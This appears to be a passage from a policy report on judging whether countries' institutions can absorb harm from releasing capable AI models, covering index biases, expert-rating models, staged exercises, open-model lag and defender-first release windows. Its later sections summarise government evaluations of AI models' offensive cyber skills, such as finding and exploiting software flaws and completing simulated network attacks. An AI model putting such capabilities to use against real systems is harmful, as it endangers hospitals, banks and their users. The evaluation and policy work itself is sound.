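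As a simple precaution, a reviewer could cap a country's law-enforcement score at its score for courts, which takes judicial independence into account. A country with 7 for its police and 3 for its courts would then get a 3 for law enforcement. This might underestimate how many fraudsters its police can catch, but it would stop the reviewer from treating unchecked surveillance as protection.

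## Estimating capacity without bias

The scores for cyber defence, outbreak response and policing mostly come from the judgements of officials, visiting experts or surveyed professionals. If all the scores were too generous by the same amount, a reviewer could subtract that amount from each one. Errors that differ between countries do more damage, because they can make a weak country look safe. Such errors can arise when governments grade themselves, as the gaps between WHO's questionnaire and its external evaluations showed. They can also come from political pressure, reputation, missing data and the weights an index's author chooses.

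### Pressure and reputation in the Doing Business scores

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries every year by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. Governments cared a great deal about their rank, and the Bank cited the report in support of $15.5 billion of lending. After staff reported irregularities in the data, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes one case of political pressure and two in which a country's reputation mattered.

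China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained that this did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then negotiating with its member governments, including China, over an increase in its capital. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China's score rose but its rank fell to 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved more. Senior staff looked for ways to raise China's rank. They had the team calculate it with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th, and considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two. In the end, a small group changed three data points on starting a business, the legal rights of lenders and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and its rank returned to 78th.

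The group looked for answers that experts could reasonably dispute. One was about a law on secured loans, which the team had first given only partial credit and now gave more. An outsider who checked that answer alone would probably have found it defensible. Machen and colleagues attributed the pressure to the president's staff and to the Bank's chief executive at the time, Kristalina Georgieva. She rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. By then she led the IMF, whose board later concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the report in September 2021.

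In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan came first in the list of countries that had improved most. One manager told the lawyers that the director in charge did not find this result credible, because Jordan was under economic and social strain. An employee he sent to check the data found them correct. The team then changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it overtook Jordan. The director also suspected the government of Azerbaijan of influencing the private contributors who supplied its data. An internal check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but on his instructions the team left out reforms on three topics, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points. He maintained that this was the right decision.

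His suspicion had some basis. NDTV reported that a panel of economists that reviewed the project had heard of multiple cases in which governments pressured individual contributors. But if an evaluator overrides a confirmed result because it does not fit a country's reputation, the score partly measures that reputation. Experts who live in a country can also be biased. Ugandan experts, for example, usually rated Uganda's democracy more positively than foreign experts did.

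The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes three layers of data review, followed by meetings with managers and comments from the rest of the Bank. These layers could catch a mistake, but employees were afraid to refuse instructions from the Bank's leadership. The Bank also sold governments advice on the regulations it was scoring, so it had an interest in their scores rising. Machen and colleagues recommended routine audits by outsiders, publication of the underlying data, and keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final.

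A developer's release review can be biased because the company may want a country to look well defended. The people who collect data on the country's institutions should therefore finish before anyone calculates what the data mean for the release. If they later change an answer, they should publish the old answer, the new one and the reason for the change.

### Missing data and chosen weights

The countries with the least data are often the ones a reviewer most needs to know about. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores economies on how well prepared they are for AI. According to its documentation, the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies in December 2024, including Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, because it had less than a quarter of the figures for one of the index's four parts. Withdrawing the scores was better than guessing, but the threshold is low, since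 a country can still have a score with figures for only two of the six indicators in the part on innovation and economic integration.

How an index handles missing data can matter more than the data itself. Suppose an index has four indicators, and a country reports 0.6 and 0.5 on two of them and nothing on the others. If the author averages the available scores, the country gets 0.55. If the author counts missing answers as zero, as ITU does when it finds no evidence, the country gets 0.28. If the country would have scored 0.1 and 0.2 on the missing indicators, the full average would be 0.35. Since the reviewer cannot know the missing scores, the result should be a range from 0.28, if both are 0, to 0.78, if both are 1.

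Data can also be missing for powerful countries. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 scores for Germany or the United States, which did not take part in the survey. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) warn that China's position in the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, probably understates its abilities because outsiders can see little of what its government does. China still rose from 23rd to 8th in a year. They link the rise to growing evidence about China's AI, but the index also changed its central question and indicators that year. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the rise reflects a change in China itself.

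Even with complete data, whoever builds an index has to decide how much each indicator counts. A panel of economists who reviewed the World Bank's *Doing Business* report criticised it for adding up unlike indicators with "arbitrary weights" and advised the Bank to publish the indicators without an overall ranking (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). Equal weights are also a choice. The 2024 Oxford Insights index used them throughout, according to *Data Critique*, a UCLA project page. If one group in such an index has five indicators and another has ten, each indicator in the smaller group counts twice as much towards the total.

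The IMF compared its simple average with one weighted using principal component analysis, a statistical method based on how indicators vary together, and reports equivalent results. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but indicators that vary together do not necessarily prevent the same amount of harm, so the check cannot show that the weights suit a risk estimate.

### What AI readiness indices measure

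The IMF says its AI Preparedness Index measures preparedness to adopt AI, which limits its use in a release review. The index covered 174 economies in 2023 and averages four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Its indicators include broadband subscriptions, science graduates, tariffs, wage flexibility and postal reliability. One counts secure internet servers and another covers government effectiveness in general, but none covers incident response, laboratory inspections or police investigations.

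Some of the indicators could mislead a reviewer. A country's score rises when more people use the internet or make payments by phone, and both also give fraudsters more targets. A country with fast broadband, good universities and widespread mobile payments would be well prepared to adopt AI, but badly prepared for its misuse if its incident response team had no one on duty after five o'clock. The IMF also cautions that several indicators record people's perceptions and advises against using the index to rank countries.

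The Oxford Insights index comes somewhat closer. Earlier editions examined how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition covers 195 countries and measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". One of its six parts, called Resilience, includes preparing for new risks to national safety and security, but it also covers the social, economic and environmental problems of adopting AI. The other five parts mostly concern a government's policies, infrastructure and use of AI. A reviewer could look at the indicators on security risks separately, but the overall rank is a poor measure of defence.

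The *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, from GCSCC, the Oxford centre that developed the maturity model for cybersecurity, is a better match. It covers both attackers who use AI and the security of AI systems. But it still measures readiness, so a reviewer would need evidence that countries that score well on it also lose less to attacks.

### What a score adds to national income

Rich countries dominate the top of the IMF's index, as the World Bank notes in a blog post, although some countries score better than the structure of their economies would predict. If a capacity score only repeats what income already shows, the reviewer could use income instead. The reviewer can test this by checking whether the score improves a prediction of actual harm that already takes income into account.

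Goldschmidt's correlations with excess deaths in 20 European countries, −0.71 for income per head and −0.69 for the Global Health Security Index, can serve as an example. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it explains, so income alone explains 50.4 per cent and the index alone 47.6 per cent. The share that both explain together depends on how closely they are related to each other:

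**share explained = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)**

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two correlations with deaths, and r₁₂ is the correlation between income and the index. If r₁₂ were 0.8 (an assumed figure), income and the index together would explain 54.5 per cent of the variation in deaths, about four points more than income alone. If it were 0.5, they would explain 65 per cent, and the index would be worth including. With only 20 countries, even a column of random numbers would add nearly three points on average. The reviewer should therefore fit the prediction on some countries or years and measure its errors on others.

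A fair test also needs capacity scores recorded before the event. *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, by Weidmann (2023), examines whether recent news affects how experts rate earlier years, and *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* argues that people who know how a crisis turned out exaggerate how well they could have foreseen it. If an expert rates a country's 2019 defences after a famous ransomware attack in 2021, the rating may reflect the attack rather than the defences. The outcome data also need to come from a source that records harm equally well in every country, because strong institutions record more of the harm they suffer.

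Another useful test is whether harm falls when a score rises. Alfaro and colleagues found that the World Bank could cite peer-reviewed research for nine of the eleven *Doing Business* indicators, but almost all of it compared countries at one point in time. Only one of the papers examined whether the outcome changed when a country's score changed. Researchers who compare countries at one point in time can easily mistake the effects of wealth for those of an institution.

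### Separating the rater from the country

If several people have rated several countries, a statistical model can estimate how strict each person is. Political scientists call it a latent-variable model, because the thing they want to measure is hidden and they can see only the ratings it produces. In its simplest form,

**rating = rater's offset + rater's sensitivity × true capacity + error**

The offset is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. The sensitivity is how much the rating changes when true capacity changes by one point. The error covers everything else, such as a misread question. A computer fits the capacities, offsets and sensitivities to all the ratings together and gives a range for each country's capacity.

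This works only if the raters have something in common. Suppose expert X has rated only country P and expert Y only country Q. If Q gets the higher rating, it may have the better institutions or the more lenient expert. Comparison cases solve this problem. Every expert rates the same short descriptions of invented incident response teams, one weak (true capacity 2 out of 10) and one strong (8 out of 10). Ignoring error, two ratings are enough to work out an expert's habits:

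| | Rating of the weak team | Rating of the strong team | Sensitivity | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 1 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert Y | 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 3 |

X gives country P a 5, so its estimated capacity is (5 + 1) / 1 = 6. Y gives country Q a 6, so its estimated capacity is (6 − 3) / 0.5 = 6. The two countries are equally capable, although their ratings differ. If Y's rating of Q were half a point too high, the estimate would be a full point too high, because Y uses so little of the scale. The model therefore gives more weight to experts like X than to experts like Y, if both make rating errors of the same size.

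Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, uses a model of this kind to measure democracy. Usually five to ten experts answer each question about a country. They choose from ordered categories, so the model estimates where each expert draws the line between one category and the next. V-Dem also has experts rate invented cases and countries other than their own, so that experts on different countries have some cases in common.

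Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman used the same approach to estimate state capacity since 1960. Their "raters" are mostly published indicators, such as a country's tax revenue and expert ratings of its bureaucracy. The model estimates how strongly each indicator is related to the underlying capacity, so Hanson and Sigman do not have to set the weights themselves. It also handles gaps better, because it gives a country with few indicators a wider uncertainty range. But the model measures what its indicators have in common, so if most of them reflect wealth, its estimates of capacity will largely measure wealth.

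The scores are also relative. A country one unit above the average is better than most, but its score does not show whether it stops 60 or 95 per cent of attacks. To convert the score into a share for the harm formula, a reviewer needs direct measurements of that share from some countries.

The model also cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. If every expert overrates rich countries by one point, the ratings still agree, and the model counts the extra point as capacity. A reviewer could test for this bias by describing the same invented team to all the experts, telling a random half that it works in a rich country and the rest that it works in a poor one. If the average ratings are 6.5 and 5.5, the country label accounts for the one-point difference. In real cases, a country's wealth may be a reasonable clue to things the experts cannot see, so the reviewer should subtract the full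 point only if the experts have detailed evidence about the institution.

### The dispute over expert bias

Raters' standards can also change over time, and political scientists disagree about whether this has happened in measures of democracy. Many believe that democracy is declining worldwide. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found that the evidence came mainly from expert ratings, so they looked instead at facts on which informed people should agree. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, winners' vote shares have if anything fallen, and leaders do not evade term limits more often than before. Since the early 2000s, governments have jailed more journalists, but fewer have been killed.

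Little and Meng suggest two explanations for the discrepancy. Leaders may be weakening democracy in ways that such facts do not reveal, or years of alarming news may have made experts harsher. V-Dem's model allows some experts to be stricter than others but assumes that each expert's standards stay the same. If all the experts become stricter together, the model will show a decline in democracy. Little and Meng think changing standards probably explain at least some of the discrepancy but do not claim to have proved it. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they stress that everyone in the debate agrees some countries are becoming less democratic.

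Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveying 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Eighty-eight per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and experts who were pessimistic about the world also tended to be pessimistic about their country of expertise. To test whether one belief caused the other, the researchers asked a random half about the world first, so that global trends would be on their minds when they judged their country of expertise.

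On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), experts who had first considered the state of democracy worldwide gave their country 0.31 on average, and the others gave theirs 0.35. This difference could be due to chance (95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.02). But the first group was significantly gloomier about restaurant quality in their country, at 0.63 against 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that gloom can spread to an unrelated topic but apparently does not affect experts' judgements in their own field.

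This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect of pessimism. It is weaker evidence about a slow change in standards, because the experts had been reading the news for years before the survey, and the order of two questions cannot undo that. The interval also includes a moderate effect. Some of the researchers help run V-Dem, though they registered most of their analyses in advance and discussed the design with Little and Meng.

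Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, searched 19 rounds of surveys on American democracy for the suspected bias and did not find it. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by contrast, links observable facts to expert scores and finds no decline in the world average, or at most a modest one. It also finds that the ratings of Freedom House, an American non-profit, fit the recent facts particularly badly.

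Marquardt and colleagues point out that observable facts can have large errors and biases of their own. The COVID-19 death counts were an example. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, treats the dispute as a disagreement about what makes a measurement objective.

A release reviewer should have experts rate the same comparison cases every year. If their ratings of an invented hospital fall from 6 to 5 when its description hasn't changed, their standards have changed, and the reviewer can correct for it. The reviewer should also compare expert ratings with facts such as how quickly hospitals install patches. If experts report that a country's defences have collapsed but its hospitals are patching as quickly as before, the reviewer should find out why before the rating affects a release.

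### Averages, products and weakest links

After making the ratings as good as possible, the reviewer has to combine them. Suppose country A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three institutions, and country B scores 0.6 on each.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by three) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the cube root) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
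| Minimum (lowest score) | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A is slightly better by the arithmetic mean and much worse by the other two. The right method depends on how the institutions work together. We assume each score is the share of cases an institution handles successfully.

The *arithmetic mean* is right when each institution deals with its own cases. If one agency protects hospitals, another banks and a third power companies, and each sector faces a third of the attacks, then A stops 63 per cent of all attacks and B stops 60. The weights should be the sectors' shares of the attacks or of the likely losses, because an author who chose them by taste could make either A or B rank higher. If power companies, where A scores only 0.1, faced more than 37.5 per cent of the attacks, B would stop more attacks overall.

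Multiplication is right when a case has to pass through each institution in turn, as a fraud case passes from police to prosecutors to courts. Country A completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1 per cent of its cases, and Country B completes 21.6 per cent. The *geometric mean*, as used in the INFORM index, ranks countries in the same order as the product but makes the difference between them look smaller. B's geometric mean is only 1.4 times A's, although B completes 2.7 times as many cases.

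The *minimum* is right when the attacker can choose where to strike and knows which point is weakest. If A's three scores describe three ways into the same network, a competent intruder will use the badly guarded one and succeed nine times in ten. The minimum is also right for a bottleneck, such as a laboratory that can test only a tenth of the samples it receives, however many clinics send.

None of the three methods fits layered defences, where any one institution can stop an attack. If the layers fail independently, A lets through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 per cent of attacks and B lets through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 per cent. A is then about seven times safer, although it has the worst single institution. Real layers often fail together, for instance because they depend on the same software, so this calculation shows the best case.

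Geometric means also need a scale with a meaningful zero. The IMF rescales each indicator so that the lowest country in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1. This works for an arithmetic mean, but with a geometric mean, a country that came last on one indicator would get 0 overall, even if it was only slightly behind the others on that indicator.

### Unannounced exercises and the 7-1-7 target

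Testing an institution directly avoids many of these problems. In an unannounced exercise, the organisers stage an event and watch what the institution does, so they can also count failures it would never notice or report.

Such exercises exist in several fields. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks introduced in 2018, hired specialists try to break into a bank's live systems using real attackers' methods, and only a few people at the bank know about the test. In New York City, actors with feigned symptoms of infectious disease paid 95 unannounced visits to 49 hospital emergency departments in 2015 and 2016. Staff masked and isolated the actors in nearly four out of five visits. In 2023, a team that included Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them,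 a failure that a questionnaire on screening policies would not have revealed.

A small number of exercises gives only a rough estimate. If hospitals in a country stop nine of ten staged attacks, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. The harm depends on the share of attacks that get through, which could then be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent. After 90 successes in 100 exercises, that range narrows to between 6 and 17 per cent. The hospitals also have to be a random sample, because volunteers are likely to be the ones that expect to do well.

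Exercises take staff away from patients, and a careless attack on a live system could do damage. Criminals could also use detailed results to choose targets. The organisers can reduce these risks by agreeing how to stop the test at once, repairing weaknesses before reporting them, and publishing national totals without naming hospitals.

Real events can provide similar evidence if officials record when each step happened. In 2021 Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which gives a health system seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the public health authorities, and seven days to complete the first response. The response includes investigating cases, confirming the disease in a laboratory, treating patients and informing the public.

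Suppose an outbreak begins on 1 March. A nurse recognises it on 6 March, the authorities hear of it on 8 March, and the first response is complete on 14 March. Detection took five days and the response took six, which both meet the target, but notification took two days and missed it. The officials now know to look at how clinics report cases, which they could not have learned from an overall preparedness score of 55.

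Aaron Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Just over a quarter met all three parts. About half met the detection target, about half met the response target, and roughly seven in ten met the notification target. The target also has a detection bias, because outbreaks that nobody notices are never recorded. Officials usually have to work out the starting date afterwards, and an earlier date makes detection look slower. Unannounced exercises help because the organisers know when the staged event began.

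Cyber agencies could likewise record when an intrusion began, when someone noticed it, when the national team heard of it, and when the service was working again. No agreed target exists for attacks that use AI, but seven days would be far too long to notice ransomware that can lock a hospital's files in hours.

### From a threat path to a published range

A reviewer could put these methods together as follows, separately for each kind of misuse and for each country or group of similar countries.

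1. *Describe the threat path.* State who would misuse the model, what it would add, which targets they could reach, and which institution could stop the attack or repair the damage at each point.
2. *Choose a performance measure for each point.* Use laws and strategies only to identify institutions that are missing.
3. *Collect evidence from at least two sources.* At least one should be outside the government's control, such as an internet scan or a random survey of hospitals. Leave gaps as gaps, and close the data before anyone calculates the effect on the release.
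4. *Correct the ratings.* Use comparison cases to estimate each expert's offset and sensitivity, and check for bias towards rich or well-known countries.
5. *Convert the evidence into shares.* Use exercises and past incidents to estimate a range for the share of attacks stopped and the share of loss repaired.
6. *Adjust for the new model.* Estimate how these shares would change if attacks became more numerous or more capable.
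7. *Combine the shares.* Follow the path, multiplying where steps come in sequence and averaging where institutions handle separate cases.
8. *Test the result.* Check whether the method would have predicted past events better than income alone.
9. *Publish the range.* Include the assumptions, the disagreements between experts and the evidence that would change the estimate, and let an outside body audit the work.

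In an example with invented figures, a model would add 200 ransomware attacks a year that would succeed without defence, each costing a hospital $1 million. The reviewer estimates that the country's hospitals would stop between 50 and 80 per cent of them and recover between 10 and 40 per cent of the remaining loss. In the best case, the added harm is 200 × 0.2 × 0.6 × $1 million = $24 million a year. In the worst case, it is 200 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $1 million = $90 million. Both extremes are unlikely. If every value within each range is equally probable and the two percentages are independent, nine out of ten results fall between about $31 million and $78 million.

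The range also shows what to investigate next. With recovery fixed at 25 per cent, the result ranges from $30 million to $75 million depending on defence. With defence fixed at 65 per cent, it ranges only from $42 million to $63 million depending on recovery, so another round of staged attacks would be more useful than another study of backups. If the country had published almost nothing and the share of attacks stopped could be as low as 20 per cent, the worst case would rise to $144 million. Missing data would then make the estimate less certain without automatically making the country look safe or hopeless.

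A wide range can still settle a decision. If the developer would delay the release for any added harm above $20 million, it would delay whether the true figure is $31 million or $78 million. If the limit is $50 million, the reviewer has to admit that the evidence does not settle the decision, and the developer should say openly whether it chose to risk a release that does too much harm or an unnecessary delay.

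Some of these steps are better tested than others. Security analysts routinely describe threat paths, and political scientists have used rater models for years, though to measure democracy and state capacity instead of resistance to AI misuse. Banks and hospitals already run exercises, but mostly against human attackers. The adjustment for a new model is the weakest step. A developer can measure what the model does to a simulated network, but has little evidence for converting that result into the share of attacks that a country's real hospitals would stop. No published study has carried out the final test for AI, which is to compare country estimates made before a release with the losses that followed. Developers could make such a study possible by publishing their ranges before the next release and paying an independent body to survey the same random sample of hospitals a year later.

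## Early access for defenders and the time before wide release

If an estimate shows that a release would do too much harm in poorly defended countries, the developer can delay it or give selected defenders access first. These steps protect people only if someone uses the time to improve defences.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time available for this work the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see that AI has, or will soon have, a dangerous capability, and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had called for nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

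Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or create a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that society cannot reliably stop them today. But she objects that while training the best model in the world becomes more expensive every year, reproducing any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can monitor a few enormous clusters, but to keep a fixed ability from everyone, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

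She would therefore use the buffer to prepare. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect from attackers who use AI, and software companies could build new AI capabilities into defensive products before attackers have them. She suggests preparing for biological attacks by screening DNA orders, developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and stockpiling protective equipment. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

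Developers can delay the end of the buffer by keeping new models private for some months or years, which Toner supports. The buffer can also begin earlier if researchers recognise a capability sooner. For example, when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short for defenders to adapt. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. A supporter of nonproliferation could add that one biological attack might kill millions, so even a leaky and expensive restriction is worth having. Toner replies that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want roughly what she wants, such as a delay of a year or two before open releases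 so that defenders can adapt first. Her disagreement is with people who want the restriction to last indefinitely, and her argument about cost is convincing against them because no restriction on chips or weights stops the cost from falling.

Other critics think the buffer has already run out for computer attacks. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are now extremely useful for many offensive tasks. It interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) as a sign that they no longer expect to keep such capabilities from malicious users.

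The buffer before wide release is also less useful to countries with weak institutions. It is about the same length everywhere, but a country can use it only if it has people to do the defensive work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The length of the buffer depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the lag was about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

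The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at computer attacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its researchers gave both kinds of model 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

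The researchers are less confident in the result for the long attacks because they have only a few simulated networks. They also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The result does not show how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026.

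Later tests suggest that the lag differs between skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing centres, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent closed models. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The strongest closed models got their own code to run in 20 of these tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

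Z.AI reported much better results for its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. If the developer's own figures are right, hardly any buffer remained for finding flaws, though some may have remained for the harder job of exploiting them.

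The buffer also ends at different times for different attackers. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. A state or a well-funded gang can obtain that many, but a lone teenager probably cannot. Other open models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

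### What institutions can do in four to seven months

In four to seven months, a bank that patches its systems every quarter gets through one or two rounds of patching. If infected computers were cleaned up only as fast as the median country cleaned up the Conficker worm, about a fifth of the infections would be gone after six months. Legislation is slower still. The United Nations cybercrime convention took ten months just to go from adoption to its first signatures.

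Training people takes longest. AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, and tasks in the second-hardest grade need three to ten years of cybersecurity experience. A government that starts training people when a capability first appears will have only beginners when it spreads.

The buffer is therefore long enough to speed up work that an institution already knows how to do. A hospital with a competent technical team can install overdue patches, close unnecessary remote logins and test its backups, but a hospital without one would first have to find the staff. Some of this investment lasts, because a team that a country hires to deal with one new AI capability will still be there for the next. A country that cannot use the first buffer will probably start the second one further behind.

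### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. A state or an organised gang might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use another country's open model, or train its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. The American government's science adviser recently accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A small hospital has few such options, so withholding a model could delay the hospital more than its attackers.

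Commey gives each group a rate at which it obtains an adequate substitute. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 13 months on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. The rates are constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer to a substitute than it was on the first day. For a group with rate r, the expected access while the developer withholds the model is

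**discounted access = r / (ρ × (r + ρ))**

where ρ is a discount rate that makes later access count for less. Commey sets ρ to 0.35. A group with access from the first day would then have 2.86 discounted years of it. If the developer withholds the model, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90. Whichever group finds substitutes faster always gets more access, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'.

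The difference would be larger for poorly connected defenders. If they needed five years on average to find a substitute, they would have only 1.04 discounted years. An immediate release would add 1.82 for them and 0.77 for the adversaries.

Commey does not conclude that developers should always release their models. Besides sophisticated adversaries, he considers opportunistic attackers, who would never go to the trouble of finding a substitute, so a public release adds nearly the model's whole capability to theirs. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of his examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, release has still added slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders'. Defenders also have more work to do after they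 get a model before it protects anything.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it τ years later. Commey counts the window as a success if a defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, the chance of success is

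**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries in a race with no time limit. The term in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose that an organisation in a country with strong institutions deploys protection in about five months on average (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline), and one in a country with weak institutions takes two years (μ = 0.5). With Commey's baseline of λ = 0.95, the chances are:

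| Length of the window | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% |
| One year | 70% | 26% |
| Two years | 72% | 33% |
| No limit | 72% | 34% |

With a one-year window, the organisation in the stronger country has about a 70 per cent chance of being ready in time, and the one in the weaker country has about a 26 per cent chance. In the weaker country, adversaries find a substitute first in half of cases. In the remaining 23 per cent or so, the public release comes before either side is ready. A longer window helps only a little, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes.

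Adversaries may also be faster than Commey assumes. If they needed six months on average, which is within AISI's range for the lag of open models, λ would be 2 and the chances for a one-year window would fall to 55 and 18 per cent. This is only a rough check. Commey warns that the lag between two releases differs from the time an attacker needs to obtain a substitute and use it, and GLM-5.2 might replace a closed model for finding flaws but not for a complete attack.

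The formula also leaves out several risks, such as a selected defender leaking the model or a patch failing. The result applies to one typical deployment, so 26 per cent is not the share of a country's hospitals that would be safe. If the developer gives early access to one bank and no hospitals, the bank's chance of success does not make hospital patients safer.

### Which release policy comes out best

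Commey then compares four policies by their overall effect on society, including the benefits of access, misuse by opportunists and the permanence of open weights. The table shows the scores for his baseline, and higher is better. He also varies thirteen inputs within chosen limits and finds the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|
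| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% of combinations |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The defender-first window narrowly ranks first in the baseline. Its best length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he advises against reading that length as a recommendation.

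All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, so the percentages do not show how likely each policy is to be right. They also depend heavily on the range of values allowed for the inputs. When Commey allowed only a narrow range, controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations. With a wide range, it was best in 32.3 per cent, just behind immediate release with safeguards at 33.4 per cent.

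The comparison is more useful for showing what the decision depends on. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. The speed of adversaries mattered less. Commey wants someone to measure, among other things, the time from access to working protection and the time that different defenders need to obtain a substitute they may legally use. Both depend on institutions and probably differ a great deal between a large bank and a rural clinic.

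### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-known case of early access for defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* reports that the company decided against a public release because the model can build working attacks for the flaws it finds. Anthropic instead gave it to roughly 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so they could search their own software for flaws.

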